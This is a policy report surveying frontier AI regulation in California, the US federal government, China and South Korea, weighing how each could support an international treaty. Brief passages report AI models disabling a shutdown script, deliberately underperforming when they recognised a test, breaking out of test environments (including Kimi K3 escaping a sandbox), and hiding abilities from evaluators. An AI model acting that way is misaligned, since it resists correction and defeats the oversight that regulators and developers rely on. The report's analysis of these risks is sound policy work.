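The first public allegations under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, ambiguous wording can make a violation harder to prove.

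The Midas Project's second accusation, in September 2026, is harder to answer in that way. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May, the document SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all with safety reports that contained no tiers.

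OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project objects that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

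On the facts Forlini gives, the Midas Project has the better argument about loss of control. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may still have violated the statute's separate requirement to publish the results of its assessments. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. The possible fine is also uncertain because the statute does not specify how to count violations. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, and $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does.

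The Midas Project did this by comparing one public document with others, so a foreign government could do the same for any large developer in California. The method is much better at exposing broken promises about publication than false test results.

California had taken no publicly known action over the missing tiers by late November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta had concentrated on a cyberattack in July 2026, in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

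On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The front page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, which may not have applied to the incident.

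The complaint under these older laws seeks an injunction, a remedy missing from SB 53's penalty section, and a court could in principle order OpenAI to change how it tests models. General law might therefore give California a limited power to stop dangerous work, but only after an attack and if a judge agrees. The investigation also shows that the Attorney General can demand information from a company once he suspects a violation, although SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no such power for routine supervision.

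In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed, according to Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### What California still has to build

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is mostly sympathetic to SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones leave people exposed. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence legislators lack. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check their claims.

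So far California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and summaries, reviews the incident reports and can pass them on, but the statute gives it no power to question a developer's staff or repeat a test. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the state must strengthen the wider system of evaluators and assessors and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The second task probably requires an amendment because of how the law now defines an incident. Other choices are still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports. At least one of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, bringing some of this expertise into the state government.

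The report also recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and so might improve itself very quickly. Most of that work would happen inside a company before any release, and the state's only regular information about it would come from the summaries of internal risk.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider international standards and whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. A treaty would need that kind of definition, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish annual reports with anonymized, combined data on critical safety incidents.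 Other governments will be able to see roughly how many incidents California has reviewed, but not which company or model was involved.

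## The US federal government: voluntary testing, chip controls and pending bills

The federal government has no statute on frontier AI, so it relies mainly on presidential orders, voluntary agreements with companies, and export controls. Only the export controls give officials strong legal power over frontier AI.

### From fighting state laws to testing models

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly treated AI regulation as an obstacle. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended limiting federal AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that year but dropped it. In December Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. According to CSIS, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible funding restrictions for states with "onerous" laws.

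An executive order cannot by itself preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law, because that takes a statute or an agency rule made under one. Without either, government lawyers have to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and there is little federal law on AI. A year after the order, California, New York and Illinois all still had their frontier AI laws.

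In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute that would preempt existing and future state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress has not enacted it. If it did, a treaty partner could have less to rely on than it does now, because the state duties to publish and report might end, along with state officials' power to enforce them.

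The administration's position shifted in April, when Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected users. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". For the first time under Trump, the government was considering reviewing models before their release.

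The order that followed was much weaker. A draft that Politico published on 22 May proposed a 90-day review. PPC Land reports that Trump planned to sign it in late May but delayed after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump was also worried about weakening the US lead in technology (Newsday, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

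The June order encourages developers to give early access to the government and to certain operators of critical infrastructure, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Including infrastructure operators makes sense for a model like Mythos, since a power company could use the month to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. The order does much less about dangers that arise earlier, because a company that is a month from release has finished training the model and may have been using it internally for some time.

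Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as signs of a more cautious stance, although both documents also aim to speed up AI adoption. That seems to describe the mood in Washington accurately, but neither document gave a regulator the power to refuse a release.

### What CAISI can see

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of the government's testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops standards and has no general power to regulate AI companies. Under President Biden, CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute.

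By June 2026 CAISI had agreements with five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined after the Mythos release. The agreements let CAISI assess a model's capabilities and what they mean for national security before the public can use it. When NIST announced the first two agreements in August 2024, it said they covered major new models before and after release.

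CAISI therefore sees some of the most capable models earlier than almost any other outsider, but it relies on the companies for access. No federal rule requires developers to announce large training runs, because Trump cancelled the Biden order that did. CAISI might never see a model that a company keeps for its own research.

CAISI also cannot block a release. If its testers found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, they could warn the company and the White House, but the company could still legally release the model. Few companies would want to, especially those that sell to the government. Informal pressure may work well in an obvious case, but it is less dependable when the evidence is ambiguous and a competitor is about to release its own model.

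Other governments can see even less. In August the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed a framework for evaluating models, which the White House declined to publish. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller AI companies were unhappy, and that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Keeping some test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but a treaty partner cannot judge what an American "pass" means without reading at least the general method.

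### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some accounts list xAI instead of SpaceX, which owns xAI. In the accord, "super intelligence" simply means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run these controls, and an external auditor should verify that they work. An independent committee of the board should oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes problems. Several signatories already did some of this.

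The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee has a looser deadline, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January too, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

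Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every date by hiring a firm in December and receive its first report a year later. The standards are also internal, so two companies could both comply while following very different standards.

Some accounts refer to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" instead of the Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses that name for a four-point plan that the same six companies agreed to after the same White House meeting, with the same provisions on controls, audits and board committees. The two names almost certainly refer to one document, so listing them as separate commitments would count it twice.

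The Accord states no consequences for a company that breaks it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks its promises might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The FTC would have to show that a company's public statements about its safety controls misled customers in a way that mattered to them, which is harder than showing that it missed a deadline. California can enforce the promises more simply if a company writes them into the safety framework it must publish there, because the state can hold the company to that framework.

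The Accord's signatories also differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies with agreements in June. A foreign government asking what "the American companies" have promised would need to check each company separately.

### Export controls

The president can restrict exports of AI chips or models under existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence to export sensitive products or technology. A person who wilfully breaks these rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, whereas none of the state AI laws includes prison sentences for executives.

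The government used export controls on finished models on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order asking companies to submit to tests voluntarily. CSIS reports that a directive blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens.

The ban does not seem to have lasted in that form. By September the EU's ENISA was testing Mythos 5. In November Anthropic made a newer version of Fable generally available and let cybersecurity and biomedical organizations apply for the matching version of Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The government had either lifted the restriction or made large exceptions to it. Officials can issue or withdraw such an order in a day, and both possibilities matter to a treaty partner.

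Chip controls have a longer history and probably a larger effect. For years the US has required licences to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could avoid this by renting the chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and using them over the internet, since no chip entered China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

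The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The estimate comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the harm or to play it down. Still, the report suggests that losing access to chips can slow a frontier developer in a way that a $1 million fine cannot.

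An agreement could use these powers without new legislation from Congress. To comply with the remote access rule, data centre operators have to know who their large customers are, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. The Commerce Department could add conditions to its licences, such as requiring operators to report training runs above a treaty's threshold or admit inspectors. It could also refuse chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement.

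The controls are currently aimed at foreign users, though. They don't apply to a company that installs American chips in Texas and trains a model there, however dangerous the model is, because the company exports nothing. The June directive let Anthropic keep training Mythos and, as CSIS describes it, let American citizens keep using it, including any who wanted to break into computer systems. China would also be unlikely to accept the controls as a safety measure while they hold back its own companies, and it would probably ask for some relief from them as part of any deal.

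Export controls could hinder verification. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so a foreign inspector might need a licence to examine a controlled model in California. On its face, the June directive would also have stopped ENISA's tests. An agreement that relies on foreign inspectors would need an exemption for them.

### The argument over light rules

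The administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies in a race with China, and that fifty different sets of state rules would slow them further. Trump has said that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and said that law enforcement would catch people who misused AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's AI principles obsolete.

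Some outside the government agree at least in part. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the companies' pledge a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open. The voluntary approach has also been fast. The Accord's first deadlines came about three months after it was signed, and Congress passed no AI legislation in that time.

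Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself, because the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions.

The administration's weakest argument is the one from complexity, since its own officials at CAISI already test these models. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for independent tests before release and a single US-led body to set standards, according to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei went furthest and asked for a federal agency that could block a release, like the one that regulates aviation. Large companies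 may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, which is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it does not make testing less feasible.

Johnson's point about obsolescence is better, though Congress could let an agency adjust the technical details. The race with China is the most serious argument, but mainly against the US restricting itself alone. If China accepted limits that the US could check, the argument would be much weaker. The US would then need domestic rules it could offer in return, and the Accord would be of little use in that negotiation because any signatory can ignore it.

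### Three bills in Congress

In early June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). By December, three stronger proposals were the leading ones. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

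All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which conflicts with the White House framework of March. They differ in how much power the regulator would have.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or status | Rep. Lori Trahan; revised version | Sen. Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
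| Approval power | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Government can block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Inspectors | Evaluations | Evaluations | Evaluations, with government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | – | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
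| Law by 4 December 2026? | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model unless officials found a problem and blocked it, while the MONITOR Act would require their approval first. A slow or understaffed regulator could therefore miss dangers under the FRONTIER Act, but would delay releases under the MONITOR Act. The FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards could also make a block harder to defend in court, because a company would argue that it had broken no rule.

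The SAFE AI Act would offer the most to an agreement on catastrophic risk. Evaluators working inside a company could learn about training and internal deployment, which a test just before release mostly misses. Limits on the growth of capabilities would come close to what a treaty to slow AI development might require. But most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, and AI has recently changed a great deal in less time.

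None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form soon. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will control the next Congress. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump still opposed federal AI legislation when the companies signed the Accord. He might accept a bill that preempted state laws, and Democrats would then have to decide whether to give up California's regulator in exchange for a federal one.

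## China: registration, security review and technical standards

Chinese officials can already keep an AI service from the public until its developer has completed a security review, a power that the bills in the US Congress would create in the United States. Chinese officials use this power mainly to control content. They have published detailed guidance on catastrophic risk but few binding rules on it.

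### A series of narrow rules

China has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one. Meanwhile, regulators add a rule whenever a new kind of product worries them. They began with the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see in news, shopping and video apps. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says these algorithms raised concerns about echo chambers and the manipulation of public opinion.

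University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes the approach as "small steps and targeted cuts". These are the main steps so far.

| Rule | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | In force March 2022 | Companies register algorithms that could influence public opinion |
| Deep synthesis provisions | In force January 2023 | Providers of tools for making deepfakes and similar content check users' identity |
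| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Providers assess and file services before offering them to the public |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | AI-generated content carries visible and hidden labels |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force January 2026 | The state supports AI research, sets ethical rules and strengthens risk assessment |
| Ethics review guideline (trial) | Issued April 2026 | AI organisations set up ethics committees, and outside experts review high-risk work |
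| Opinions on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Developers get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of AI services, published draft rules on chatbots that imitate human companions. According to Legal 500, current rules already cover such services.

Of these rules, only the Cybersecurity Law is a statute, and its amendment brought AI into national law for the first time. Government departments wrote the others. Seven departments jointly issued the generative AI measures and could rewrite them without a vote in the legislature. This helps the departments keep up with the technology, but it gives a treaty partner little assurance that a rule will last.

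### Before a chatbot goes public

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), a Chinese company with a chatbot has to go through the full procedure if the service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". That description fits almost any chatbot open to the public.

The company starts with a security assessment, which it can do itself or commission from an outside body. The assessment is based on TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that became the basis for a national standard in 2025. Under it, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and draws 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% limit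 prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

Most of the risks these questions cover concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and individual rights. A 90% pass rate makes some sense for these risks, because one bad answer usually does limited harm. The same rate would be far too low for questions about making a pathogen, because a single bad answer could give a terrorist the information they needed.

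According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the company then files its algorithm with the central CAC and, separately, its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, in this case Zhejiang's. A company that only builds an application on someone else's filed model has the lighter duty of registering the application with the local office.

In practice, filing works much like licensing, because a company should not open its service to the public until the authorities have accepted the filing. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, cite an earlier comparison that also describes China's system for certain AI services as a licensing regime.

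After the launch, the company must label what the chatbot produces. If users can make synthetic video or audio, it must also check their identity by phone number, ID card or a similar method, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Under the 2023 measures, officials can make the company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Unlike California's attorney general, they can suspend the service without first persuading a judge if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it.

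### The register and its enforcement

The register grew from 64 generative AI services in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). By the end of 2025 it held 748, and local offices had registered another 435 applications built on filed models (MLex, 2026, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*). The CAC announced 48 more services for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records another 72 for March and April. If none has left the register, the total at the end of April was 868 services and 530 applications.

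These figures show that Chinese officials can make a whole industry submit its products for review. They are much less informative about frontier AI, because a homework app and the country's most capable model go through the same procedure. The CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed it but not their security assessments, so a foreign government cannot check how a listed service performed.

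Enforcement has also increased. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. The University of Turku reports that local regulators have acted against services that had not filed. The CAC's regular "Qinglang" (clean cyberspace) campaigns now cover AI misuse and deepfakes. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition, including some against people who built fake DeepSeek websites.

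None of these cases concerned weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Enforcement campaigns also tend to bring many cases while an issue is a priority and few afterwards. A treaty on dangerous training runs would need inspectors who keep checking even when the issue is no longer a priority.

### Who makes and enforces the rules

The CAC is a government regulator, but it also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. This gives it more political weight than an ordinary agency and less independence from the Party leadership. Its provincial offices receive the generative AI filings and deal with companies directly.

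The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry and its technical standards. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led project linked to the ministry that would test large models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. The Ministry of Science and Technology has led work on the rules for research ethics. Courts decide who pays for harm. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, including on fault and platform liability, according to *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (MLex, 2026).

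TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most of the technical detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. The committee works under the CAC's guidance, and research institutes and companies help draft its standards. In late 2025 it was planning security guidelines for AI chips, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. If a treaty required chips to record how their owners use them, China's version of the requirement would probably begin in a committee like this.

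State-backed laboratories advise the regulators and build models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is the most important of these for catastrophic risk. Its researchers help explain official policy and have written a risk framework for frontier developers.

### Guidance on catastrophic risk

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and the three versions show growing official concern. In the first, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) describes that version as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

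The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, China Daily reported. In his view, the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats several of these dangers as having already happened. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. One of its general aims is to study norms for catastrophic risk that countries could agree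 on.

A negotiator could copy much of this into a treaty's preamble. But the framework imposes no penalties, and it makes innovation the "first priority". It also lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. Chinese negotiators could therefore cite it if they asked for relief from US controls as part of a safety agreement.

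Guidance from TC260 may still influence companies more than similar guidance would in the United States. Companies need the CAC's approval for their next product, so they have a reason to follow what its standards committee recommends. TC260-003 also began as a technical document, and companies now have to meet the standard developed from it. Regulators could turn parts of the framework into filing requirements in the same way, without waiting for a general AI law.

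They have moved a little in that direction with AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. In May 2026, three departments issued opinions that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes as the first systematic Chinese policy on agents. The opinions name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. "Opinions" usually set a direction for officials and industry, so the duties will probably become enforceable only when regulators write them into rules or standards.

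*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security think tank GCSP, reports that TC260's framework has a special tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP, which would match California's threshold. However, the 2026 framework grades systems by how people use them, how intelligent they are and how widely they have spread, so a treaty partner should not assume that Chinese law has a compute threshold.

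GCSP also reports that a framework by the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, "requires" developers to test for extreme risks before release. The framework resembles the safety frameworks of American companies, and it shows that Chinese researchers would understand what a treaty meant by a dangerous-capability test. But the two organisations cannot compel anyone else to follow it, so it applies only to developers that choose to adopt it. The international safety pledges that the Chinese developer Zhipu signed in 2024 are also voluntary.

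Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent these risks are. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. These results suggest that the filing procedure has not prevented this obvious kind of malicious use, although a commentary in Caixin Global describes China's tools as effective against malicious use in general.

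Chinese leaders paid more attention to AI risk during 2026. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, urged the government to set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Straits Times reports that he was especially worried about American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which he thought could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Fear of foreign models could lead China to seek an international agreement or to build stronger models of its own.

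Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from China and the United States and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, which gives some reason for optimism about an agreement. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and the American ones included President Biden's order on AI, which has since been cancelled.

### Research models, open weights and state projects

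The 2023 measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model far more capable than anything on the register, use it to speed up its own research, and never file it. The ethics guideline might cover some of this work, because it calls for AI organisations to set up review committees and for outside experts to review certain high-risk systems. But none of the main rules requires a developer to tell the CAC that it is starting a large training run.

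Chinese officials are preparing safety standards that would apply from development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), and the planned AI law would cover computing power as well as data and algorithms. They have given no timetable for the standards or the law.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave a larger regulatory gap in China than in the United States because leading Chinese developers release so many of them. The duty to file depends on offering a service, so a company that only publishes a model's weights probably does not have to file. Anyone who uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China must file. Suspension, like an EU recall, would come too late once people had downloaded the weights. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the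 developer cannot repair every copy. It adds, correctly, that outsiders can hardly audit the safeguards of closed models.

The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments and anticipate that independent researchers will test open models, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

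Military and other state projects do not offer chatbots to the public, so they can stay outside the filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A treaty that relied on the CAC's register would miss a state laboratory training a dangerous model for the army, and the CAC might not have the authority to ask about it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for military systems.

### Could a treaty fail inside China?

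*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would have each country set up an AI regulator with considerable political independence. The regulator could license large models, stop training runs and dissolve companies. Some critics think this design would fail in China.

They expect the regulator to give way to pressure, because it would answer to the same leadership that wants Chinese AI companies to succeed. It might begin by overlooking one under-reported training run or accepting a test in which a model hid its abilities. After enough small concessions, it would either lose track of what the leading laboratories were doing or keep quiet about what it knew.

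Local governments could also obstruct enforcement. Generative AI filings go through provincial offices, and provincial leaders gain from the growth and prestige that a successful AI company brings. They might delay an inspection or help the company prepare for it. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly obstructed air pollution controls after 2013, when they under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. The practice declined only after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials.

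The laboratories themselves might cheat on a treaty. A company could train several models just below the treaty's compute threshold and then combine them, or use grey-market chips unknown to inspectors. The company's internal controls might not stop this. In 2023, security researchers found that the app of Pinduoduo, a large shopping company, exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with competitors' apps.

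Finally, China's national government could change its mind about cooperating. It has more reason to cooperate while China depends on foreign chips, and that reason will weaken as Chinese chips improve. The United States could abandon a treaty for similar reasons if it thought it was about to pull ahead.

The critics still suggest a model for an agreement with China: civil nuclear power, where China has built competent oversight without an independent regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese facilities and works with the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, both of which sit within ministries under party leadership. An AI treaty could likewise require skilled inspectors and checkable records, and put less emphasis on the regulator's independence. It could also provide local officials with equipment and training, which would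 give international staff a reason to be in the country. The party committees inside Chinese technology companies might help with enforcement if the leadership told them to.

China's existing regulation is the first reason to expect it to carry out a treaty. The CAC has made hundreds of companies submit their services for review, and it can suspend one that disobeys. The legislature can also move quickly. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 its standing committee ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization and voted to amend 15 laws at the same meeting. Ratifying an agreement that sets up an organisation is much easier than limiting what companies may train, but if the Chinese government wanted implementing legislation, it would face few of the obstacles an American president would.

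In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group, one of the country's most powerful companies, two days before trading was due to begin. The critics cite this as an example of political pressure on regulators, but it also shows how quickly the authorities can act against a powerful company. The leadership could probably stop a training run just as fast if it wanted to.

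Local obstruction also seems a smaller danger for frontier AI than it was for air pollution. Hebei and Shandong had a huge number of factories, while a frontier training run usually needs a large data centre full of advanced chips. Central inspectors could visit every data centre of that size if they knew the locations. To find them, China would have to extend its rules from services offered to the public to computing power, and get records from the companies that supply the chips and electricity.

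A more important limit of the nuclear model is that China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which of its civil facilities to open to international inspectors. If an AI treaty gave China the same choice over data centres, other countries would still have to find any undeclared ones themselves.

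## South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom: light laws and state testing

South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom develop few of the world's most capable models and regulate AI lightly. South Korea has a binding law with small fines, Japan has a law with no penalties, and the United Kingdom tests models by agreement with the companies that build them. All three would still matter to an international agreement because they have government testers, and South Korea and Japan also supply inputs that AI chipmakers cannot easily replace.

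### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act regulates "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields such as health care, the transparency of generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI, its term for frontier models. Officials overstated the novelty of the safety rules when they called them a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), since the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

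The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), which cites the ministry's notice. California uses the same figure. Another firm, Baker Botts, describes a draft safety notice that did not rely on compute alone, so a company above the threshold might still argue that its model falls outside the rules.

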